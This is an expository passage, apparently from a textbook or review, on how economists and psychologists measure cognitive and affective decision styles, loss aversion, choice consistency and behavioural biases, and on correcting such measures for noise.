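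Some participants then chose between a 50 percent chance of €300 and a sure payment that rose in steps of €10. Others chose between €100 now and a larger sum in a year, with the annual interest rate rising by 2.5 percentage points at each step. Everyone had a one-in-seven chance of being paid according to one of their choices. The median person offered the gamble valued it at €80, well below its average payment of €150, and the median person offered the delayed sum wanted a return of nearly 30 percent to wait a year.

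Ability had a correlation of −0.23 with risk aversion and −0.12 with impatience. A person one standard deviation higher in ability (roughly the 84th percentile rather than the median) valued the gamble about €12 more and needed about 4 percentage points less interest to wait. These relationships remained after Dohmen and colleagues controlled for education and income. Economists usually assume that γ and β are unrelated to ability. If they are related, the people who reason worst also tend to be the most cautious and least patient, and their mistakes and preferences may push their savings in the same direction.

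The link with risk is less certain for the reflection test. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (Glöckner and Jekel, 2026) found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between reflection and risk aversion among 249 people, most of them students. More reflective people did make more consistent choices in lists of gambles. Some of the caution that other studies found in low scorers may therefore be error, since careless choices can look like risk aversion.

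### Counting contradictions

Economists have their own test, taken directly from the definition of a rational agent. They check whether a person's choices could all come from one set of consistent preferences, rather than marking answers right or wrong.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, asked 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel to make 25 decisions each. Each time, they divided money between two accounts, knowing that a fair draw would decide which one paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each round. Dividing the money so that both accounts paid the same was safe, while putting everything in the cheaper account gave the highest average payment and the most risk. Either choice could be rational, so the researchers didn't have to decide how much risk people should take.

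Choi and colleagues checked the choices against a stricter version of the weak axiom. If someone's choices rank A above B and B above C, that person must not choose C when A was available for less. Sydney Afriat proved that choices pass this test exactly when some utility function that always rises with consumption can explain them. Because one slip of the mouse can make a person fail, they used Afriat's index of how badly the choices fail, which measures how far all the person's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared.

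Ana and Ben's combined purchases would be contradictory if one shopper had made them. Each week they spent 48 when the other week's basket would have cost 45. If the budget were only 45 each week, the other basket would no longer be cheaper than the budget, and the contradiction would disappear. The index for their combined purchases is therefore 45/48, or 0.94. Scored separately, Ana and Ben would each get a perfect 1.

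The Dutch participants averaged 0.88, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent. Random choices score much lower. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated random choices in a similar experiment with 22 decisions, and only 1.5 percent of the scores were above 0.9. In the Dutch panel, older people scored about 0.05 lower than younger people, and people with low incomes scored about 0.03 lower than those with high incomes.

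A high score does not guarantee sensible choices. Someone who puts everything in the first account in every round never contradicts themselves and scores 1, even though the second account would have paid more with the same probability in many rounds. About 2.5 percent of participants did almost exactly this.

Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever handled the finances in each of the 517 households in their main analysis. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 percent more wealth. Other versions of the calculation gave 15 to 19 percent. The estimate hardly changed when they also allowed for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. This is a striking result from 25 small decisions on a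 screen, but the study can't establish causation. Managing a larger fortune might teach people to choose consistently, or something the survey missed might improve both consistency and wealth. The sample is also small for a study of wealth, and the link was weaker when the researchers measured wealth in euros instead of proportions.

### How much a correlation of 0.11 amounts to

Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking Styles and Decision Making*, combined 89 samples with 17,704 people. They compared people's thinking styles with how often they made the decision that logic or probability theory counts as correct, which may not be the best decision for the person. Correct decisions had a correlation of 0.11 with a reflective style and −0.09 with an intuitive style.

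If reflection and decision quality both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that about 535 of every 1,000 people who are more reflective than the median make better decisions than the median person, compared with 465 of every 1,000 who are less reflective. This difference is far too small to predict what a particular person will do. It could still matter to a lender if the share of people who took out a bad mortgage were 7 percentage points higher in one group, so a modeller can't dismiss it just because it is small for individuals.

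The average correlation of 0.11 mixes tasks in which thinking style matters with tasks in which it hardly does. The correlation was as high as 0.29 when the task suited the style, as a problem that takes calculation suits a reflective style. A correlation of 0.29 would make the split about 590 to 410. Time pressure weakened the advantage of reflection. A modeller should therefore look for estimates from decisions similar to the one in the model.

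Part of the advantage may come from intelligence, because reflective people tend to be more intelligent. *Meta-analytic relations between thinking styles and intelligence* (Alaybek, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 samples with 15,569 adults and found a correlation of 0.27 between a reflective style and intelligence. The correlation for an intuitive style was −0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People who rely on intuition are therefore not noticeably less intelligent than others, which is further evidence against treating intuition as a lack of reflection.

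### Whether the tests measure style

If the questionnaires and tests all measured the same habit, their results would agree closely. The last column of this table shows, using the same bell-curve calculation, how many of 1,000 people in the upper half on one measure would also be in the upper half on the other. If the two measures were unrelated, the number would be 500.

| Measures | Source | Correlation | In the upper half on both |
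|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test and intelligence | Glöckner and Jekel | 0.62 | about 710 |
| Reflective style and intelligence | Alaybek and colleagues | 0.27 | about 590 |
| Reflection test and Need for Cognition | Frederick | 0.22 | about 570 |
| Reflection test and choice consistency | Choi and colleagues | 0.19 | about 560 |

The studies tested different people, so small differences between the rows don't mean much. But the reflection test has much more in common with an intelligence test than with a questionnaire about whether people enjoy thinking.

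Many psychologists suspect that the reflection test mostly measures numeracy, since all three questions involve numbers. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), an adversarial collaboration run jointly by researchers who disagreed, compared eight questions of this kind with eight mathematical problems that were about equally hard but had no tempting wrong answer. The questions with tempting answers predicted other outcomes better. That is good evidence that the test measures something besides mathematical skill, but earlier studies had concluded the opposite.

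Glöckner and Jekel tested whether reflection still matters when a problem has no tempting wrong answer. Participants made 250 choices between two stocks after seeing four predictions about each, along with how often each source was right. More reflective people more often picked the stock that probability theory favours, with a correlation of 0.32. But after controlling for intelligence, age and sex, the effect of reflection fell by more than half, and what remained could have been chance. Reflective people took no longer to decide, and they seemed to combine the information in the same way as everybody else, only more consistently.

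This makes it hard to use the test to count people like Jonas, who could work out the offer but doesn't. Low scorers include some who didn't check and some who couldn't have solved the problem anyway, and the two groups would respond differently if, say, a bank printed the correct calculation on its loan offers. A modeller who needs to separate them should also measure intelligence or numeracy. Questions without arithmetic also help. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* (2026) describes one in which you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are now in. The tempting answer is first, but you are second. The psychologist Sobkow found that verbal tests of reflection depend less on numeracy and mathematics anxiety.

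Familiarity with the questions is another problem. Someone who remembers the bat and ball question can get it right without resisting the intuitive wrong answer, and Glöckner and Jekel note that people who know the questions do better. This can distort the ranking of people, because students and regular survey participants are more likely than others to know the questions. Researchers now use longer tests with less famous questions, or new versions of the old ones, as in *Math Anxiety and Metacognition* (2026). New wording makes a memorised answer useless, but people may still remember that such questions contain a trap. A longer test is also more reliable, since one lucky guess changes a score out of three a lot.

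Questionnaires avoid these problems, but people may describe themselves wrongly. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025), people who said they closely checked their own thinking were, if anything, worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The questionnaire was reliable, meaning that people answered its items consistently, so they were consistently mistaken about themselves. Similarly, the women in Frederick's study said they deliberated longer than the men, yet they scored lower on the test and gave the tempting answer more often. People who don't check their thinking may well not notice this. Those who answered 10 cents, for example, thought the question was easy.

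Self-reports still predict some behaviour. Ayal and colleagues gave 81 students six questions that often produce biased answers, such as preferring a 9 in 100 chance to a 1 in 10 chance because 9 is the bigger number. Students in the upper half of the analytical scale gave the biased answer 47 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent in the lower half. The researchers had also told some students beforehand that research shows logical decisions are best, and told the others the same about intuition. This advice produced the same gap, 47 against 58 percent, so thinking style mattered about as much as a sentence of advice, at least in this small group of students. Selart notes that most measures of cognitive style rely on self-report and that critics recommend combining several methods.

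The index of choice consistency doesn't depend on self-knowledge, but a person's score may not carry over from one kind of decision to another. Choi and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of an ability that people use in many areas of life. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing how 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain chose in a lottery experiment with how they had bought meat and vegetables over the previous two years. The average scores were almost the same, 0.94 in the experiment and 0.95 in the shop, but a customer's score in one was essentially no help in predicting their score in the other.

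In a second experiment with 302 other customers, consistency in lotteries correlated at 0.41 with consistency in dividing money with a stranger, and at 0.31 with consistency in buying food on a screen. So the score carries over somewhat between tasks that look alike. Consistency in the supermarket in one two-year period correlated at less than 0.2 with consistency there in another.

Part of the reason may be that the index works badly on groceries. Chen and colleagues shuffled each customer's spending patterns across months and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. They clearly were for 77 percent of customers in the lottery experiment, but for only 23 percent in the supermarket, where discounts and seasons also affect what people buy. So the absence of a correlation is weak evidence that careful investors are careless shoppers. It does mean that a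 modeller studying grocery spending can't take the share of inconsistent people from a lottery experiment. The connection with wealth may be more secure, because saving and investing are more like dividing money between risky accounts than buying vegetables is.

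## Measuring affective style

Jonas turned down the friend's offer out of dread, but an economist can't tell from that alone what is unusual about him. He may react to losses more strongly than most people, or react normally and be bad at calming himself down. Or he may feel and recover as others do, but treat the dread as a reason to refuse where someone else would ignore it. Psychologists measure these habits separately, and each one changes a different part of a model of choice.

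### A measure for each habit

Researchers often measure how strongly people react by recording how much they sweat. Electrodes on the fingers track the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal, so a researcher can compare someone's responses to losing and winning a dollar. People can't easily fake these responses, but the signal doesn't distinguish fear from excitement.

A common way to regulate a feeling is reappraisal, thinking about a situation differently so that it has less emotional effect. Morawetz, Mohr and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity*, measured how well people do this by showing them unpleasant photographs. Participants simply looked at some of the photographs and tried to weaken the feeling with others, for example by telling themselves that it was only a picture. They then rated their emotional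 state from −5 to +5, and a person's score is the average difference between the two sets of ratings. The score measures what people can do when asked, so it is closer to an ability than a style. *Why Do We Take Risks?* instead treats regulation as a habit, and contrasts reappraisal with suppression, which is holding back the emotional response.

Cornelia Betsch's Preference for Intuition and Deliberation scale, which she introduced in 2004 in *Präferenz für Intuition und Deliberation (PID)*, measures how far people trust their feelings when they decide. People rate nine statements about feelings and nine about planning from 1 to 5. *Preference for Intuition and Deliberation Scale (PID)* gives one of the statements about feelings in English as "With most decisions it makes sense to completely rely on your feelings". Betsch thought that the Rational-Experiential Inventory failed to separate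 feelings from mental shortcuts, and she wanted a scale for feelings only. Her scales also overlap less with ability than the inventory's do. Among 293 students, scores on a logic test correlated at −0.09 with her intuition scale and 0.05 with her deliberation scale, compared with −0.22 and 0.28 for the inventory's two scales.

Researchers often sort people into types. People above the median on intuition and below it on deliberation count as intuitive, and people with the opposite pattern count as deliberate. Betsch classified 72 students as intuitive and 83 as deliberate this way, and 137 were high on both scales or low on both. These counts mostly result from splitting the scales at the median, so they are poor estimates of the shares of decision types in a population. If the two scales were unrelated, the method would classify about a quarter of any population as intuitive and a quarter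 as deliberate, even if everyone in it strongly trusted their feelings.

### Putting feelings into a model

Suppose a fair coin toss pays 15 or costs 10. An economist can let feelings in by multiplying losses by a weight, w, so that the toss is worth

½ × 15 − ½ × w × 10 = 7.5 − 5w.

Lena and Paul differ only in w. Lena's w is 1, so the toss is worth 2.5 to her and she accepts. Paul's w is 2, so the toss is worth −2.5 to him and he refuses. Paul is loss averse, meaning he gives a loss more weight than an equal gain.

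Others would refuse the same toss for different reasons. In this table, Ines has no special dislike of losses, but her relative risk aversion is 4 and she spends 100 a year. Jonas refuses anything that could cost him more than 5.

| | Win 15 or lose 10 | Win 1.50 or lose 1 | Win 25 or lose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena (w = 1) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Paul (w = 2) | refuses | refuses | accepts |
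| Ines (γ = 4) | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| Jonas (limit of 5) | refuses | accepts | refuses |

The smaller toss distinguishes Paul from Ines, because she hardly notices a loss of 1 out of 100 while he counts every loss double. Ordinary caution would explain Paul's refusal only if his γ were about 33, and someone that cautious would take a certain 51 over a coin toss between 50 and 100. The larger prize distinguishes Paul from Jonas, because Paul weighs it against the loss while Jonas's decision rule leaves it out, as it did with the friend's offer.

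People can also react strongly to a vivid but unlikely outcome. Someone who treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 as if it were 1 in 100 would pay up to 10 for insurance against it, although the average loss is 1. To model this, an economist has to change the weight on the probability rather than the weight on the loss.

A simple way to include regulation is to write w = 1 + r(1 − s), where r is the strength of the reaction and s is the share of it that the person manages to calm. Paul has r = 1 and s = 0. If he learned to calm 60 percent of his dread, w would fall to 1.4, the toss would be worth 0.5 and he would accept. He would then choose exactly like a less reactive person with r = 0.4 and s = 0. Their choices would differ only when Paul was too tired or hurried to calm himself.

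### Thinking like a trader

In 2009 Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues tested whether people can lower w on purpose. Participants chose between sure amounts and gambles for real money. In one part of the experiment they considered each choice on its own. In the other, the researchers told them to think like a trader and treat each choice as one of many in a portfolio. Thinking like a trader made people less loss averse and narrowed the gap between how much they sweated in response to losses and to gains.

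Sokol-Hessner, Camerer and Phelps (2013) found the effect again in *Emotion regulation reduces loss aversion and decreases amygdala responses to losses*, which repeated the test with 40 people in a brain scanner. The amygdala, a region involved in fear, responded more strongly to losses in more loss-averse people. That response fell most in the people who were best at reducing their loss aversion, and their response to gains did not fall in the same way. In a later experiment, the group gave people propranolol, a heart drug that directly blunts arousal without sedating them. Loss aversion fell by an amount that depended on the dose and the person's initial loss aversion.

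This is good evidence that w partly reflects feeling. One instruction was enough to change w, so it is also awkward to treat it as a fixed number. If a bank began showing customers their whole portfolio instead of each fund separately, w might fall, and a model fitted to their earlier choices would fail in the way Lucas described.

Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2019) report in *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion* that loss aversion has been found in many settings, including among professional traders, taxi drivers and even capuchin monkeys. They also report that it is generally stronger for large stakes and that experience reduces it without removing it. But *Prosocial Gains and Losses* cites studies that found no loss aversion for small and medium losses, which makes a single w for all stakes doubtful.

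It is less clear whether regulating feelings makes people take more risks in general. Morawetz and colleagues describe earlier studies in which it did. In one, people watched unpleasant film clips and then earned money by pumping up a balloon that could burst at any moment. Those who had reappraised their feelings took more risks. In another, people who habitually reappraised their feelings took more risks and paid less attention to changes in the odds. But people who calmed themselves by imagining a relaxing scene took fewer risks.

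Morawetz and colleagues found that people took fewer risks after weakening their feelings than after just looking at an unpleasant photograph. After each photograph, participants chose between an investment with a sure return of 5 percent and a risky one with an average return between 5 and 11 percent. They made 144 choices, one of which was drawn at random and counted for real money. The difference appeared in a first sample of 22 people and again in a second of 29, but it was small, at 0.24 and 0.16 standard deviations. In the second sample, choices after weakening feelings did not differ reliably from choices after neutral photographs.

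These results may not contradict the trader experiment. A trader reappraises the loss itself, whereas Morawetz's participants were calming down about a photograph unrelated to the investment. Morawetz and colleagues suggest that the self-control used on the photograph carries over into the next choice and makes people more careful. If so, the s in the formula for w should apply only to feelings that the choice produces.

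### The Iowa Gambling Task

The best-known test of whether feelings help people choose well is the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and usually draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss, and the player can learn which decks are good only by drawing from them.

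| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in 10 cards | Total loss in 10 cards | Net result of 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 1,250 | −250 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 1,250 | −250 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 250 | +250 |
| D | 50 | 1 | 250 | +250 |

In the original experiments, healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, kept choosing A and B, although their reasoning was otherwise intact. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that these patients sweated after wins and losses but, unlike healthy players, did not begin to sweat before reaching for a bad deck.

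Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. It holds that past losses leave behind bodily signals, which return when a person considers the same option again and steer them away before they can say what is wrong with it. On this account feelings improve choices, so someone like Jonas might do well at a task he has to learn by experience.

*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* sets out the main objections to Damasio's hypothesis. Players may simply work out which decks pay, and it is unclear whether the feelings come before or after the choices. Healthy players also use very different strategies. Defenders reply that other kinds of evidence support the hypothesis, and that Damasio never claimed the signals must be unconscious or replace reasoning.

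Deck B is a more awkward problem. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a growing number of studies in which healthy players keep preferring it. The deck wins on nine cards out of ten and loses 1,250 on the other. If bodily signals steered people away from painful losses, they should steer them away from B first. Players who prefer B seem to choose by how often a deck wins, which they can do with or without feelings.

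If feelings help, people who trust them should do better at the task. *Bayesian techniques for analyzing group differences in the Iowa Gambling Task* describes a test in which 70 students in Basel played the game and then filled in a questionnaire about their decision style. The researchers compared the 19 students who were clearly intuitive with the 19 who were clearly deliberate and left out the other 32. Both groups learned to prefer the good decks overall, and neither learned to avoid deck B. The results were 3.64 times more likely if the groups did equally well than if one did better, and 5.38 times more likely if they learned in the same way than if they didn't.

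The researchers then fitted a model of learning in which each player has a loss weight like Paul's w, along with numbers for sensitivity to the size of the amounts, forgetting and consistency. They compared 16 versions, one in which the groups were the same and 15 in which they differed in some way. The version without differences came out best, about three times as probable as the one in which only the loss weight differed. When they tried to sort the 38 players by their choices alone, without the questionnaire results, they couldn't recover the two groups.

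This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers gave each of the 16 versions the same starting probability, about 6 percent, and the one without differences ended with 20 percent. The other 15 share the remaining 80 percent. With 38 players, a modest difference in w could easily go unnoticed.

### Comparison with cognitive style

Most of the experiments on feelings involved between 20 and 70 people, many of them students. Researchers studying cognitive style have much larger samples; Choi and colleagues, for example, drew on a national panel. *Emotion-related impulsivity and risky decision-making* (Elliott, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) is an exception among the work on feelings, a meta-analysis of 51 studies with 14,957 people. In those studies, people who tend to act regrettably when their emotions run high took slightly more risks in laboratory tasks, with an effect of 0.086. Treated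 as a correlation, that is close to the 0.11 that Phillips and colleagues found between reflection and good decisions.

Experimenters can change people's feelings and watch their choices change, whereas studies of cognitive style mostly compare people who already differ, which leaves open what causes what. But an experiment that changes everyone's feelings doesn't show how much people differ when nobody instructs them, which an economist needs to know to choose between a model with one agent and a model with several.

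In *Good Thinking or Gut Feeling?* (Thoma, White and colleagues, 2015), traders scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test than other bank employees and people outside finance, but the three groups gave their own intuition similar ratings. Employers may select reflective people as traders, or trading may teach reflection.

### Trait or mood

Paul's loss aversion, w, might be 2 all his life, or a passing emotion might have affected his result. In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, briefly seeing an emotional face changed how people with little anxiety weighed losses. A correlation between loss aversion and an emotional habit also doesn't show which causes the other. Among the depressed patients in *Heightened aversion to risk and loss in depressed patients*, those who usually suppressed their feelings were more loss averse, but sensitivity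 to losses might cause the suppression instead of resulting from it.

A test of a lasting trait should give similar scores weeks or months apart, whatever the person's mood on the day. Betsch's scales do fairly well. When 198 students answered again after two weeks, the correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.76 for intuition and 0.59 for deliberation. After six months the correlations were 0.76 and 0.74, but only 21 students answered. Morawetz and colleagues measured reappraisal in a single session, so their scores can't show whether someone who calmed down easily that day would do so a month later.

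A trait should also show up in different kinds of decision, and the evidence for that is weaker. Betsch's students described how they would handle various situations, such as whether to make the first move after quarrelling with a friend. They said they would go by intuition 77 percent of the time in situations that invite it and 10 percent in situations that call for thought. Intuitive types chose intuition more often than the others in both kinds of situation, but the situation mattered far more than the type. *Bayesian techniques* cites evidence that the same person may rely on feelings in one area of life and deliberate in another, which could explain why a general questionnaire did not predict play with the four decks.

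To find out whether Paul's w is a trait, a researcher would have to measure it on several days, record his mood each time, and check whether w predicts his behavior outside the laboratory, such as how quickly he sells shares after prices fall. If his w stays near 2 whatever his mood, an economist can treat it as a trait. If it reaches 2 only when he is in a bad mood, the model needs a variable for mood, and Paul and Lena may be the same type of person.

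## Separating lasting differences from noise

Suppose Paul takes a test of loss aversion twice, and his w is 2 in March and 1.3 in September. His mood may have changed, he may have misread a question, or he may have been so close to indifferent about some of the tosses that he could have chosen either way. These are all sources of noise, which researchers also call measurement error. Noise makes people look more varied than they are, since someone who answers erratically can score far from the average without having an unusual style. It also hides real connections between traits.

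### How noise shrinks a correlation

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If the reliability is 0.4, noise produces the other 60 percent. When people take a test twice and their errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability.

Now take two traits, such as loss aversion and reliance on gut feeling. Noise in one score has no connection with noise in the other, so it doesn't make the scores move together. It does widen the spread of both, and a correlation is the tendency to move together divided by the spreads. So

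observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

If two traits have a true correlation of 0.6 and each is measured with a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 700 of every 1,000 people in the upper half on one trait are also in the upper half on the other. Going by test scores, the number would be only about 580. Testing more people doesn't help, because a larger sample just gives a more precise estimate of 0.24.

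Noise can also create a false finding. Suppose reflective people save more only because they are more intelligent, and the true correlation of intelligence with both reflection and saving is 0.6. Reflection and saving then correlate at 0.36, and controlling for intelligence should reduce this to zero. But if the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.25 remains even when reflection and saving are measured perfectly, and a researcher may conclude that reflection matters in its own right. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, warn that economists may be identifying "new" phenomena in this way. They replicated three classic experiments with students at the California Institute of Technology, and the results changed substantially once they allowed for noise.

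### Measuring twice

Their remedy is to measure everything twice and use each measurement to correct for noise in the other. Suppose a researcher has March and September scores for both loss aversion and reliance on gut feeling. The researcher starts by predicting each person's March loss aversion from their September score. With a reliability of 0.4, someone who scored 2 standard deviations above average in September should be only 0.8 above it in March, because on average the rest of the high score was noise. The predictions keep the lasting part of the differences between people and drop the March noise.

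The next step is to measure how strongly reliance on gut feeling rises with these predictions instead of with the raw scores. In the example, the slope is 0.24 with the raw scores. The predictions are only 0.4 times as spread out, so the slope becomes 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. Economists call the September score an instrument for the March score because it moves with what they want to measure but not with the error in the March score.

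Neither month is better than the other, so the researcher also uses March as the instrument for September. Reliance on gut feeling has two scores as well, which makes four combinations per person. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv put all four into a single calculation and count them as one person when working out the margin of error. To turn the slope into a correlation, the researcher rescales it by the lasting spread of each trait, which she also estimates from the repeated scores. Here the two reliabilities are equal, so the answer stays at 0.6.

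Simply averaging the two scores would help less. It would raise each reliability from 0.4 to 0.57, and the observed correlation would be 0.34.

The correction works only if the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. If Paul takes both tests on the same bad morning, his mood affects both and the method counts it as part of his character. Leaving months between the tests mostly solves that problem, but then any real change in Paul counts as noise. The method also multiplies chance errors in the 0.24 by two and a half, so it needs a large sample. *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) used a sample of 4,282 people in the Netherlands and found that the correction improved correlations between measures of risk preference. The method corrects only the correlation for the group, so Paul's own w remains as uncertain as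 before.

### Seventeen biases in 845 people

*We Are All Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) is the most thorough study to measure the same people's thinking errors more than once. It surveyed members of an American online panel that RAND, a research institute, built to be nationally representative. In the first round, which began in late 2014, 1,427 people completed about an hour of questions. In October 2017 the researchers invited them back without mentioning that the questions were the same, and 845 finished both rounds.

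Stango and Zinman looked for 17 biases, which they define as departures from a clear standard. Someone who wants a healthy snack in five weeks but a delicious one right now has a present bias, and 15 percent of people answered that way. Impatience alone is not a bias, because there is no correct amount of patience. To measure loss aversion, they offered a coin toss that wins $80 or loses $50, first once and then six times. Both gambles are favourable on average, and 64 percent of people turned down at least one. Nearly all the questions used hypothetical money.

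The median person showed 10 of the 17 biases. Nobody showed all of them, and only about one person in twenty showed fewer than 6. Even the smallest departure from the standard counted, so the figure of 10 sounds worse than it is. In the supplement to a companion paper on the same survey, Stango and Zinman report that 53 percent of people contradicted themselves at least slightly when dividing money between two accounts, in a shortened version of the test that Choi and colleagues used. Only 7 percent did so by more than 20 percentage points. The same cut-off reduces the share with present bias about money from 26 percent to 3 percent.

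The counts had a standard deviation of about 2, roughly what chance would produce if everyone were equally likely (10 in 17) to show each bias, so the spread alone isn't evidence that people differ. Measuring people twice gives better evidence. If luck produced the counts, people with the same count in both rounds would cluster around 10, with a spread about 30 percent smaller than everybody else's. Stango and Zinman found that it was only modestly smaller.

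Education is a poor stand-in for these differences. The number of biases varied more among people in the most educated group than between the most and least educated groups. Stango and Zinman could explain little of the variation even with everything else they had measured, including income, intelligence, personality and how long people spent on the survey. The middle half of the sample showed between 53 and 71 percent of the biases. After they removed the variation that the other characteristics explained, the range was still 56 to 69 percent.

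Once corrected for noise using the double measurements, the average correlation between two biases was 0.13. It was 0.25 among biases that theory groups together, such as two kinds of present bias. The average correlation between biases and cognitive skills was −0.25, so people with stronger skills tended to be less biased, though they were more averse to losses and to unknown odds.

The four cognitive tests correlated with one another at between 0.16 and 0.42 before correction for noise and at 0.58 on average after it, as expected when several tests measure one underlying ability. After correction, about 700 of every 1,000 people in the upper half on one test would also be in the upper half on another. For two biases, the figure would be about 540 even after correction, so noise can't explain why the biases are so weakly correlated.

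The companion paper, *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable* (2020), examines whether biases last. It counts 25 biases because it counts opposite biases separately, such as those towards the present and towards the future. The share of people with each bias changed by only 2 percentage points on average over three years, but individuals' results were much less stable. The average correlation between a person's rank in the first round and in the second was 0.33, about the same as for standard measures of patience and a little lower than for risk aversion. When Stango and Zinman used people's other biases as instruments, the average correlation rose to about 0.80.

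Together, the two figures imply that around 40 percent of the variation in a single measurement is real (0.33/0.80), and that most of the real part lasts for three years. A modeller who gives each person a short test once and treats the scores as fixed traits is therefore mostly modelling noise.

The 0.80 is the less certain of the two figures. Some people may be careless in every survey they take, which would make their errors similar across tasks and look like stable biases. Stango and Zinman argue that such problems would more likely lower the estimate. They also found that excluding people who seemed to make little effort hardly changed the uncorrected correlations. People with steadier finances or moods did not have noticeably steadier biases, so changes in circumstances don't seem to explain much of the movement. But the 845 are the people who came back, and they may be steadier than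 those who didn't.

### More than one dial

If biases came from a single lack of rationality, an economist could measure each person's rationality with one number. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could produce the correlations between many measured ones. They follow intelligence research, where scores on very different cognitive tests can be traced largely to one factor.

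Stango and Zinman (2023), in *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less*, reduced the 17 biases and three standard measures of patience and risk aversion to four factors, which concern beliefs, the quality of decisions, discounting, and attitudes to risk and uncertainty. The 2020 working paper version had eight factors, but it started from 29 measures because it also included the four cognitive tests and five personality traits.

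Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Econographics*, measured 21 behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, using real money where possible. They repeated many of the measurements and used the Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv correction. A method related to factor analysis produced six components, including one for generosity and trust, one for punishing other players, and one for overconfidence.

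Attitudes to risk, which economic models usually describe with a single parameter, γ, fell into two separate components. The most people would pay for a lottery ticket was almost unrelated to the least they would accept to sell one. Measuring γ by selling people tickets will therefore reveal little about how they behave when they already own something risky. Aversion to unknown odds belonged to a third component.

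In *Is it All Connected?*, Dean and Ortoleva (2015) studied 11 behaviours in 190 people in a laboratory. Because each person did every task, the researchers could distinguish links between particular behaviours from a general tendency to be irrational. They found links between particular behaviours. For example, people with strong loss aversion also tended to ask much more for a lottery ticket than they would pay for it. But people who broke the rules of expected utility were no more likely than others to be present-biased.

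| Study | What went in | Groups of related measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Ortoleva | Choices under risk and uncertainty only | 3 |
| Stango and Zinman, published version | 17 biases, patience and risk aversion | 4 |
| Chapman and colleagues | 21 behaviours, 8 of them towards other people | 6 |
| Stango and Zinman, working paper | 17 biases and 12 other traits | 8 |

The number of groups depends on what the researchers chose to measure and on their judgment, so there is no single right count. Stango and Zinman call the choice "as much art as science", and one common rule of thumb would have let them keep just one factor. The published version also leaves some room for a single general measure, since the factors for beliefs and for the quality of decisions are correlated and both are weaker in people with higher cognitive skills. Such a measure might work for mistakes of that kind, but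 it would not capture patience or attitudes to risk. It would also rank people backwards on loss aversion, because people with higher cognitive skills are more loss-averse.

Whether the same people have several biases matters for a model with a fixed share of "irrational" people. In the survey, 15 percent of people were present-biased about snacks and 64 percent were loss averse. If a single trait caused both biases, all of the 15 percent could also be loss averse. If the biases are unrelated, only about 10 percent of people have both. These two assumptions would give a modeller different estimates of how many people avoid a risky, slow-paying savings product for both reasons, and of how many would buy it if a reform removed one of them.

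### Taste or difficulty

Correcting for noise removes errors that vary from one occasion to the next, but not errors that a person repeats every time. Many economists now think that much of what looks like taste is repeated error. *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics* (Enke, 2024) reviews the research, starting from the idea that people often know what they want but not which choice would get it for them. For example, hardly anyone, whatever their β, can work out how much more of their income to save if the interest rate rises from 0 to 4 percent.

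Faced with a hard question, people simplify. One of the habits Enke describes is to give a rough answer that responds too little to the facts, as if the person had mixed the right answer with a middling default:

answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default,

where λ is lower when the problem is harder. Suppose someone doesn't mind risk at all, has a λ of 0.6 and a default of 50, and has to value lottery tickets for a prize of 100. A ticket with a 10 percent chance is worth 10 to this person, but they will say 26. A ticket with a 90 percent chance is worth 90, and they will say 74. An economist who reads the answers as tastes will find a gambler in the first case and a cautious person in the second. Next month the answers will be much the same, so they will pass any test of stability.

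Stango and Zinman lean towards this reading in the published version of their study. They take their results to support models in which basic limits on thinking or attention produce several biases at once. But Enke has little doubt that many of the patterns economists have found are genuine preferences, richer than the textbook ones. So researchers have to settle separately for each behaviour whether it reflects a preference or a limit on thinking or attention.

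One way to check a measurement of preferences is to repeat it with a different method. For example, an experimenter can ask people to choose between a sure $14 and a coin toss for $30, or ask what sure amount the toss is worth to them. Since the 1970s, experimenters have found that people look more cautious when they choose than when they state a value. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that this difference can arise even if people have stable preferences, though many psychologists had concluded from it that they have none.

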